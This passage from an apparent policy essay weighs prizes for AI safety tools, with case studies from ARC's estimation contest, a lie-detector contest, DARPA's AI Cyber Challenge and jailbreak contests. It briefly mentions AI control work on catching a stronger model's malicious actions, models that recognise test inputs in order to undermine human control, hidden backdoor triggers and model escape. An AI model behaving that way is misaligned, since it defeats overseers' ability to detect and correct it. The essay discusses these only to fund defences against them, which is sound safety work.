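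A tool's value also depends on which other tools are already in use. Suppose two monitors each catch the same 80% of attacks. Whichever is adopted first prevents most of the harm and the other adds nothing, although both would get the same score in any test. A government could cap its total spending on prizes, but it would still need a way to divide the money.

### Which problems suit a prize?

Delaney argues that prizes work best when nobody can predict who will succeed and judges can easily verify a solution. If the likely winner is obvious, the funder might as well pay that group in advance. Publicity also helps, because people will work for reputation as well as money.

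On these grounds, Delaney considers tools for verifying how people use computing power the most promising candidates. One example is a device that would let a data centre run AI models but not train new ones. A funder could specify in detail what the device must do and how much it may cost. Delaney ranks AI control second. This is the study of how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its users. A funder could hold a contest for a weak model that catches a stronger model's malicious actions, setting a minimum reliability and a limit on computing power.

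Delaney thinks some interpretability problems are also suitable, but is pessimistic about writing technical criteria for a solution to alignment as a whole. He considers AI policy a poor fit because judging it is subjective. The easiest problems to judge may not be the most important, so a government that relied only on prizes would probably neglect some of the work it most needed.

### A fixed technical target

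The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, started a contest of this kind in 2026 with AIcrowd, a company that hosts competitions. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) write in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they eventually want to find out whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the system on many inputs may not reveal this, because a very capable system could recognise which inputs are traps. They therefore want methods that use a model's weights to work out what it will do.

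The contest begins with a much simpler problem. Contestants receive the weights of a small neural network, which the organisers have set at random. The input x is a list of random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The network has L layers and transforms the list at each one:

h₀ = x, and hₖ = ReLU(Wₖhₖ₋₁) for k = 1 to L.

Here Wₖ is the table of weights for layer k, and ReLU again replaces negative numbers with zero. Contestants must write an algorithm that estimates the average of each number in the last layer over all possible inputs.

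The obvious way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and average the results. This sampling is slow because halving the typical error takes four times as many runs. For a single number z that is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, a formula does better, giving the average of ReLU(z) as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average of 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

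In a network with several layers, the numbers stop being normally distributed after the first ReLU, so the simple formula no longer applies. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) instead track a summary of the distribution from layer to layer. The summary includes the averages and the covariances, which measure how pairs of numbers vary together. It can also include corrections called higher-order cumulants, which describe how far the distribution is from normal. On networks with four hidden layers and 256 numbers per layer, the best versions of this method beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

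The method becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᵐ, where L is the number of layers, n is the width of each layer and m is the highest order of cumulant in the summary. ARC ran the contest to find a better method.

AIcrowd originally gave each entry this score for each network, with lower scores being better:

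score = average squared error × max(0.5, C/B).

C is the amount of computing the entry used and B is the budget. An entry with an error of 2 that used 60% of the budget would score 1.2 and beat an entry with an error of 1.5 that used the whole budget. The minimum of 0.5 stopped contestants from winning with an inaccurate method that used very little computing. If an entry went over budget, the grader replaced its estimates with zeros.

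ARC first announced prizes of at least $100,000, and the pool later grew to more than $150,000. The organisers also changed the networks between rounds (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026; AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width (n) | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers (L) | 8 | 32 | 16 |
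| L/n | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Prizes for the best scores | None | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Prize for the best algorithmic idea | None | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The organisers set a precise target and contestants met it, but the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be improved forms of sampling, the approach ARC wanted to replace. AIcrowd explains that the organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive.

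jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a contestant's review written with help from a language model, gives a striking example. One team found a way to cut the error of ARC's third-order method by 77% on 32-layer networks. Its error was still about eight times that of a good sampling method on the same networks. A prize based only on the score would have ignored an advance that ARC might have valued highly.

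Entrants can also manipulate the measurement. Hilton and colleagues warned at the start that entrants could hack the program that counts computation, for example by changing the counts held in memory. In Phase 1, entrants could use outside software if they accepted a penalty for the time it took. In Phase 2, the organisers banned it, along with any other computation that the counter would miss. Every entry now goes through automated checks, and a person reviews the cases they can't settle.

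In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a thread on the contest's forum, a contestant pointed out that one entry used exactly the same amount of computing on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. This suggested that its author had tailored it to the public networks. The organisers replied that they would use only new, secret networks to decide the prizes. According to the census, two entries at the top of the Phase 1 leaderboard had errors too small for any published technique to explain, and the organisers removed them.

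A computer can score entries like these very cheaply, so most of the expense is in designing the rules and keeping them sound. The organisers had to fix the counter during the contest and planned to regrade the entries its faults had affected. A government could expect at least as much trouble with a $47 million prize.

A winning algorithm would predict the average behaviour of a random network with less computation than running it takes, but it would still be a long way from a safety tool. Training gives a real model's weights a structure that random weights lack, and Hilton and colleagues say that good estimation methods are hard to design even for tiny trained networks. Nobody has a formula for everything people might type into a chatbot, and "undermining human control" would need a precise definition before an algorithm could estimate how likely it was. ARC is betting that methods for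 random networks can be adapted to trained ones, which the contest score can't test.

Success with trained networks could still be extremely valuable. If a failure happens once in a million runs, sampling takes about a million runs to find one example. Wu and colleagues found that their method's advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer. A method with the same advantage on real models could estimate the small probabilities that officials need in order to value a monitor.

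### A hidden test

The second way to judge tools is to run them on examples that the developers have never seen. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) was a contest to build lie detectors for language models, with $50,000 in prizes. Nine independent teams wrote the datasets in advance. The organisers defined a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, and ranked detectors by their average score across all the hidden datasets. Contestants had to let the organisers publish their code under the MIT licence, and a government would need a similar condition.

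Writing the test probably cost far more than the prizes. Cadenza Labs' call for proposals, *Red Team*, offered each team a $10,000 stipend, up to $2,000 for computing and another $15,000 for a dataset that met the agreed specification. If all nine teams received the full amount, the test cost $243,000, nearly five times the prize money. Because a test loses much of its value once its questions are public, a government that ran the contest every year would have to keep paying for new tests.

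EleutherAI, a research group, led the public leaderboard for most of the contest. Its *aletheia retrospective* (2026) describes how the test could mislead. The leaderboard used two datasets. On one, the organisers' own simple detector already scored 0.961 (guessing scores 0.5), so contestants had little room to improve, and a government that paid for high scores would have bought almost nothing new. On the other, the same detector did hardly better than guessing.

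EleutherAI also found that a detector could score well without reading any sign of a lie. Its researchers picked 60 trivia questions that a model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired every question with the same reply, in which the model said it didn't know the answer, so the replies contained no evidence about which were lies. Three other models still scored between 0.66 and 0.76 at picking out the lies, apparently by checking whether they knew the answers themselves. This method fails when a model lies about itself, for example about its own plans, and such lies may matter most for safety.

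Cheating is harder with a hidden test than with a public one, but contestants can still break the rules about what a tool may use. One early entry scored 0.90 when EleutherAI's score was 0.71, but the organisers later disqualified it for using a more powerful model than the rules allowed. The people who write the test could also leak questions to a contestant. The government should bar them and their employers from entering, and withhold some questions from each team.

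### An expert panel

A panel can consider things that no score measures, such as whether an idea is likely to lead to further progress. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) used a panel within its own contest. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) set aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the method that most improved ARC's understanding of the problem. ARC said it was less interested in methods that relied heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or code that nobody could follow.

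ARC planned to save time by starting with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries, but a promising new method may score badly at first. The team that improved on ARC's third-order method also entered a sampling method, which scored about 18 times better than the improved method. Judges who read only the top few entries might never have reached the improved method, which was the more original of the two.

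Saving time matters because good judges are scarce. Suppose 200 people enter and three experts spend five hours on each entry. At $200 an hour, judging costs $600,000. If a score cuts the list to 20, judging costs $60,000. In a quick 2022 study of a very large alignment prize, Rethink Priorities assumed that running a $1 million pilot could cost ten times the prize. It expected these costs to matter much less for a $1 billion prize.

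According to the same study, outsiders are unlikely to spend months on a problem if the only criterion is that five alignment researchers like the answer. Researchers also disagreed about which questions were most important. The study is old and took its author only about 16 hours, but a government would still face both problems.

Entrants who know a panel's members are best placed to game it. Delaney worries that entrants will learn what the judges like to hear and concentrate on looking good. A language model can now help anyone write a convincing explanation of a method they don't understand, which is presumably why ARC asked entrants to label any explanation they hadn't checked. Conflicts of interest are a bigger concern for large prizes, because many qualified judges work for AI companies or hope to. Khan found that nineteenth-century juries often favoured wealthy or well-educated entrants,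 which is a good reason to publish the criteria and require tests wherever possible.

### Paying after the results are in

The fourth option is to wait a few years and then reward the tools that proved useful. By then, reviewers can see whether other researchers built on a tool, whether the faults it found were real and whether attackers learned to get past it. They still can't see the disasters it prevented, but they have much better evidence than a panel has on the day of publication.

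A comment on Delaney's article proposes a detailed version of this. For each of ten years, ten juries would decide who had done most to make things go well in that year. The first jury would meet one year later and the last ten years later, and each would award $10 million. The 100 awards would cost $1 billion in total. Because each year's work would be judged ten times, a tool that looked trivial at first could still win later, and one that was merely fashionable might win only once or twice.

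Waiting wouldn't stop developers from trying to claim credit for other people's work, and those with publicity departments would have an advantage over a student who had the original idea. Judging would also be expensive, because the programme would need ten juries in a single year at its peak. Delaney expects advanced AI to take over some of the judging, which would lower the cost, but a government should hesitate to let an AI company's model judge that company's tools.

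Delaney also argues that waiting could save money. If a funder's investments grow quickly, it can pay a much larger prize later from the same initial sum, and the gain could easily be more than twofold. A commenter replies that this works only if the funder expects a higher return than the entrants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, £2 million next year is worth no more to an entrant than £1 million today.

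A government could even lose money by waiting. Suppose it borrows at 4% a year, while a start-up needs a 20% return to satisfy its investors. A prize paid in five years would have to be about $2.5 million to be worth $1 million to the start-up today. At the government's interest rate, that prize would cost about $2 million in today's money, twice as much as paying $1 million now. Many small developers couldn't wait five years however large the prize, so Delaney suggests combining grants with prizes.

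Paying only for successes doesn't necessarily save money either. If one tool in five proves useful and nobody can tell in advance which, developers will want a prize five times as large to make up for the risk. The government gains if developers know more than officials about which tools are likely to work, since those with poor tools won't enter. It also gains if better evidence stops it from rewarding tools that don't work. Waiting is therefore worthwhile when a few years of use will provide good evidence of whether a tool works, as with a monitor that attackers try to beat every day. It is much less worthwhile when the harm the tool is meant to prevent is too rare to show up in that time.

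### When the method goes out of date

Researchers may have moved on to different methods by the time the results are available. Delaney warns against prizes for particular approaches to interpretability, citing the declining interest in sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations in a more readable form.

Suppose a government had promised $10 million in 2024 to whoever first halved the error with which sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations. It might now owe the money for an improvement that few researchers needed, and the prize would have kept people working on the method after they had better options. Sparse autoencoders may still be useful for some purposes.

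A safer approach is to reward a tool for completing a task, whatever method it uses. Delaney mentions a $50,000 contest in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hid a trigger in an open-weight model and asked people to find it. Contestants could study individual neurons, train a sparse autoencoder or invent something new. The organisers could easily check answers because they had planted the trigger, much as the organisers of the US government's AI Cyber Challenge planted bugs in software. The main weakness of this approach is that a tool may find planted faults more easily than those that arise in training.

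Even a well-chosen job can become too easy or stop mattering, so the government has to be able to revise it. ARC did this between rounds, but contestants whose Phase 1 programs relied on outside software had to rewrite them before they could enter Phase 2. A change like that could ruin a developer who had spent $30 million on a tool. The government could limit the risk by running rounds of one or two years and guaranteeing that the job won't change during a round.

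## What have prizes for AI security and safety produced?

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a prize competition for building programs that find and repair security flaws in other software without human help. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. The finalists had to publish their systems to collect their prizes.

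These systems use AI to protect ordinary software, whereas a safety tool tests or monitors an AI system. The economics are similar, though, because anyone can copy the code and most of the benefit goes to people who never learn that a flaw existed. So the challenge is probably the best available evidence of what a government gets when it pays developers to publish their code.

### A prize combined with a subsidy

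DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) describe three stages, with prizes of up to $29.5 million in total.

| Stage | Prizes | What a team had to produce | Did it have to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-business contest, early 2024 | $1 million each for up to seven firms | A plan of up to 20 pages | No |
| Semifinal, August 2024 | $2 million each for seven teams | A working system | Yes |
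| Final, August 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | One of the three best systems | Yes |

Only $8.5 million, or 29% of the total, depended on the results of the final. Trail of Bits (2025), the New York security firm that came second, described the $2 million as money for refining each system for another year. The payment therefore rewarded the first year's work and, in effect, funded the second. This helped small teams that couldn't have waited until 2025 for their money.

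For the final, each team also received $85,000 in cloud computing and $50,000 in language model credits, according to *SoK*, a systematic study of the competition by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). Zhang and colleagues include members of several finalist teams and employees of Kudu Dynamics, which helped run the competition. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives a higher figure for the credits, $50,000 per team from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The difference may be credits that teams used while preparing for the final.

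The semifinal and final prizes totaled $22.5 million, which averaged about $536,000 for each of the 42 teams that entered. When only one team in six wins a prize, Tideman and Mecherikunnel's multiplier for failed attempts would have to be six instead of three.

### How the organisers scored the systems

For the final, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, such as the file-transfer tool curl. The seven systems then worked on the programs for about 143 hours, with no human help allowed.

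A system earned up to 2 points for proving that a flaw existed, which meant finding an input that made the program crash or misbehave. It earned up to 6 points for a patch that fixed the flaw without breaking anything else. The value of each fell by up to half as time passed:

points = maximum × (0.5 + time left / (2 × time allowed)).

A correct patch that arrived halfway through the time allowed was therefore worth 4.5 points. To discourage guessing, the organisers also multiplied a team's points on each challenge by

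1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of its submissions that were correct. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, but one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%.

The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand so that language models couldn't have seen them in training. They also checked each patch against every team's proofs, which made it harder to win points for a superficial fix. Both measures defend well against the kind of faked evidence that Chari and colleagues worry about. They were possible because the organisers knew where the planted flaws were, but nobody has a similar list of the faults in a real AI model.

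Team Atlanta, which combined researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits scored 219.4 and Theori, a security company, scored 210.7. Theori lost 16.3 points to penalties for inaccurate submissions. Without the penalties, it would have come second and won $1.5 million more.

Team Atlanta owed much of its lead to the fact that its two closest rivals' systems stopped working partway through the competition. Zhang and colleagues also found that many of the flaws didn't require a new technique. They ran fuzzing, a standard method that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. They then gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, the proof of each flaw, and it correctly patched 33 of them for about $120 in model fees. A system that applied these techniques reliably would have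 finished in the top three.

The teams made technical progress, finding 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, but the prize mostly rewarded careful engineering. Users of a monitor may need that most, although a government hoping for new ideas could be disappointed.

The score also missed some good work, as it did in the Alignment Research Center's estimation contest. The team 42-b3yond-6ug got only 14.2 points for patches because of a fault in its submission software. Jeff Diecks of the Open Source Security Foundation, which advised the organisers, says on its podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that one finalist was among the best at writing patches but failed to submit many of them. He doesn't name the team, but it is probably 42-b3yond-6ug.

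Automatic tests can also pass bad patches. Claude Code produced 53 patches that passed every automatic test, and human reviewers rejected 20 of them. Some stopped a program from crashing without fixing the cause, and one made images come out with the wrong colours at their edges. A government that paid for safety tools because they passed automatic tests would probably pay for some with similar flaws.

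### How many flaws did they find?

DARPA first announced that the final had contained 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63. The systems found 54 of them, or 86%, and patched 43. That is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found. (DARPA's article describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, which doesn't fit its own numbers.)

At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 22 of the planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%) (DARPA, 2024). The improvement can't all be credited to the prize, because the programs and planted flaws were different, the teams had more computing, and commercial language models had improved in the meantime.

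The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 when it announced the results, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, reports that engineers eventually reproduced 27. The total probably rose because people were still checking the results. Some of the 27 were not security problems. For example, the developers of Apache POI, which reads office documents, tell users to expect errors when it processes a file, so they didn't treat an input that caused an error as a security problem.

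DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, and compared this with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw. The comparison understates the systems' cost because it leaves out the prizes and two years of development.

### Published but hard to run

DARPA's release condition gave finalists two weeks after the final to publish their systems under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that decides which licences count as open source. Four teams published on the day of the results, and DARPA has since confirmed that all seven systems are available. AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* has links to them, along with the planted flaws and the scoring software.

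DARPA had a good way to enforce the condition. Finalists had to hand over all the code needed to build and run their systems before competing, and DARPA reserved the right to publish the code of any team that didn't publish it themselves. A government could do the same with a safety tool if the developer was willing to give it a copy before winning the prize.

But the published systems weren't much use to anyone else at first. More than six months after the final, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) described all seven as "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had designed them for the competition's cloud computers, which the organisers had since shut down. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines. Four teams had added a version or instructions for running their systems locally, but users still couldn't combine one team's method for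 finding flaws with another's method for patching them.

The teams also duplicated a lot of work. Each built its own software for tracking its spending on language models and for testing patches, and DARPA's rules forbade teams from sharing their technical approaches. Delaney's warning that prizes encourage secrecy and wasted effort seems to have been right in this case.

Chin and colleagues, who are mostly at Georgia Tech, built a common framework, also called OSS-CRS, that can run such systems on a single machine. Users can switch to a newer language model by changing a setting, so the systems should go out of date more slowly. Adapting the three parts of Atlantis that find flaws took a little over eight working days, not counting the time spent building the framework. The adapted system then ran for up to a day on each of eight open-source projects, with a budget of $50 for language models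 each time. It found 10 previously unknown flaws, three of them serious.

DARPA could have required those eight days of work, which is very little for a $2 million prize. A government that wants people to use a tool could hold back part of the prize until an independent engineer has installed the tool on an ordinary computer and run it on something new. For a probe, that would mean training it on an open model that the developer hadn't used.

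### Who uses the systems now?

OpenSSF, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, now hosts OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain, which a team from Texas A&M University built. It has also accepted a third tool. The projects' hosting therefore doesn't depend on the original teams, although somebody still has to maintain them.

The later results are encouraging. According to Woeste, FuzzingBrain has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, including software for printing and for storing user accounts. The projects' developers have confirmed 43 of the flaws and patched 36. Team Atlanta has used OSS-CRS to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, and 42-b3yond-6ug has found 12 in and around the Linux kernel and 10 elsewhere.

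The teams found 109 flaws in total, if no two teams found the same one. If each flaw is worth $10,000, well within the range that companies pay for such reports, together they are worth about $1.1 million. At that value, the systems would have to find 2,250 flaws to cover the $22.5 million in prizes. A repair could be worth far more if it prevents an attack on a hospital. Even so, the systems will probably need many more users before the competition pays for itself.

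Woeste's examples all come from teams that took part in the competition, so they don't show that publication has spread the systems to anyone else. DARPA and ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research, have also continued to pay the teams, adding $1.4 million for those that applied their technology to real software used in critical infrastructure. This may be a sensible way to fund the work that follows an invention, but it makes it impossible to tell how much the systems would have been used without more prize money.

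The people who receive the reports also have limited time. Chin and colleagues say curl's developers ended their bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for reports of security flaws, after AI-written submissions overwhelmed the reviewers. Diecks says some developers found it too aggressive when a team they had never met sent them a finished patch. The teams' working group suggested describing the problem first and offering the patch for consideration. A prize for tools that find faults in AI models could create the same burden for the companies that have to check the reports.

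### Did the prize cause the release?

All seven finalists published, but some might have done so without a prize. University researchers usually want to publish, and at least three of the teams had university ties. According to DARPA (2025), 42-b3yond-6ug brought together students and professors from five universities, Texas A&M academics led FuzzingBrain, and the hacking group Shellphish began at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Trail of Bits, a business, already contributed to open-source software.

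The competition also selected for teams willing to publish. Entrants knew about the publication condition before the semifinal, so any developer with a valuable secret could stay away. DARPA barred the companies that had signed agreements to support the competition, which apparently kept out Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A prize for safety tools would most need to persuade companies like these.

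Companies that did enter could keep some of their work secret. The condition covered everything a team created for the competition, including trained models, but not intellectual property that existed before the official start in March 2024 or commercial products that a system relied on. Fewer companies would probably have entered without these exemptions, but the exemptions could leave a published system dependent on something users have to buy. A government paying for a safety tool should at least require a list of any parts that aren't published.

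The finalists' choices put a rough upper limit on what secrecy was worth to them. A team that accepted the condition was sure of $2 million, and could expect another $1.2 million on average if it had an equal chance of winning each final prize. A team that valued secrecy at more than about $3.2 million would have done better to refuse. This limit is far below the $45 million of exclusive value in the earlier example of a tax on secret tools, so we can learn little from the competition about what it would cost to buy a secret from a frontier AI company.

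A fairer test would be whether the 35 teams that lost in the semifinal published, since they didn't have to. If most did, the requirement to publish probably made little difference. It may have mattered a lot if few did, though some teams would have not published because their systems weren't very good. For the finalists, the prize probably affected when and how completely they published more than whether they published at all.

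### What US law allows

DARPA ran the competition under section 3719 of title 15 of the US Code, the main law on federal prize competitions. It bars the government from gaining an interest in an entrant's intellectual property without the entrant's written consent, though the government may negotiate a licence. Tideman and Mecherikunnel propose abolishing the inventor's rights, which federal agencies therefore can't do through an ordinary prize competition. Agencies can make publication a condition of the prize, which entrants can accept or refuse.

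A developer that publishes code under an open-source licence keeps the copyright, and the licence determines what others may do with the code. DARPA accepted any approved open-source licence, but these differ in how they treat patents. The Apache 2.0 licence expressly lets users use the contributors' patents that the code would otherwise infringe, while the MIT licence doesn't mention patents. A government that wants a safety tool to be free to use should require a licence that covers both copyright and patents.

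The law also limits who can win. A company must be incorporated in the United States and have its main place of business there, and an individual must be a citizen or permanent resident. Foreigners could join a team in the AI Cyber Challenge, as Team Atlanta's Korean members did, but DARPA excluded government bodies of any country. The UK's AI Security Institute couldn't have won a prize under these rules for its Inspect framework.

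The same law gives entrants some protection against a government that refuses to pay, because an agency can't announce a prize until Congress has appropriated the money or another funder has committed it in writing. But DARPA's terms made payment subject to the availability of funds and allowed DARPA to change the rules by posting a new version online. A developer deciding whether to spend $30 million on a safety tool would want a firmer promise of payment.

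Congress is considering a larger role for AI prizes. *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), from the Office of Senator Cory Booker, describes a bill that would direct the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, to run competitions with prizes of at least $1 million. Its sponsors include Republicans and Democrats from both chambers. CongressDocket's summary of the Senate version, *Prize competitions for artificial intelligence research and development*, says at least one competition would be for using AI against cancer, with at least $10 million for each winner. Companies could win prizes only if they were based in the United States, as under current law.

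FedScoop's *NSF would award millions in AI prizes under bipartisan Senate bill* describes a similar proposal from 2024, under which the NSF would have chosen problems in fields such as cybersecurity, energy and health. That discretion would let the agency offer a prize for safety tools but not require it to. To get tools that everyone can use, the agency would also have to write its own condition requiring their release, as DARPA did.

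### Prizes for tests and attacks

Other prizes have gone to tests instead of complete systems. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, divided $250,000 among eight winners of SafeBench, a competition for new ways to measure AI safety. One winner, Cybench, tests how well AI models can hack. Another, AgentDojo, tests whether an AI agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. Researchers published both in 2024, before the awards, so winning can't have prompted them to publish, but the chance of winning may have.

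Stanford AIMS, whose competition to predict models' answers closed on 30 November 2026, offered recognition instead of cash. The best teams present their methods at a workshop, and every team that entered gets a share of the credit for a research paper about the results. Entrants submitted code that gave the probability of a correct answer, and the organisers marked it with the Brier score:

score = average of (p − y)².

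Here p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 if the AI system answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. A prediction of 0.8 scores 0.04 when the answer is correct and 0.64 when it is wrong, so lower scores are better.

Academics may well value a place in the final ranking more than keeping their code secret, so requiring the top ten teams to publish under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence is probably a very cheap way to get code released. It is unlikely to work on a company that sells evaluations.

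A release condition can also be a bad idea. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports on a contest offering $300,000 to people who find ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies. A successful attack helps the company that built the model fix the weakness, but if the contest published the attack before the fix, anyone could use it. Publishing it afterwards might help other developers test their own models, but the attack might still work on copies of an open model that people downloaded before the fix. The sponsor of such a contest should wait until the affected companies have had time to respond, and keep some attacks secret for longer.

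### Paying AI companies to inspect one another

*公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the largest new offer, prizes of $5 million to $20 million for getting frontier AI companies to help inspect one another's safety before they release a model. SFC (Survival and Flourishing .Com) set up the prizes. It distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to *Grant Funding Award*, its standard letter to grant recipients. Tallinn will provide at least $5 million. He will also add $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million, which would bring the total to $20 million.

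Each inspection would involve three organisations. An independent, non-governmental group with experience of auditing AI would start and lead the inspection. One AI company would agree to be inspected. A second would work for the group as a contractor, supplying expert staff, computing power and AI systems. The inspectors would look for dangers that arise before release, such as the theft of a model or a model escaping from its closed test environment.

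Publishing the results of an inspection can't share most of its benefit. If inspectors find a weak lock on one company's data centre, their report won't secure anyone else's. Inspections are rival in a way that code isn't, because an engineer can't spend the same week on two of them. The inspectors could publish their methods and some general lessons, but they would have to keep many details secret to protect the company. Each new model or data centre would also need another inspection, so a continuing contract would be more suitable than a single prize.

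The prize could still be worthwhile, because people outside the company would suffer much of the harm from a stolen or escaped model. It might also provide expertise that money for independent auditors can't, since few people outside frontier companies have worked on systems like theirs. But a company would be letting a competitor's staff see its defences, and $20 million is a small sum for a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the companies would need a reason other than the money to take part.

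The government may be supplying one. In December 2026 the White House said that AI companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). If they do, SFC's money would be most useful for the part of the work that ordinary auditors can't do, which is bringing in a rival's engineers and computers.
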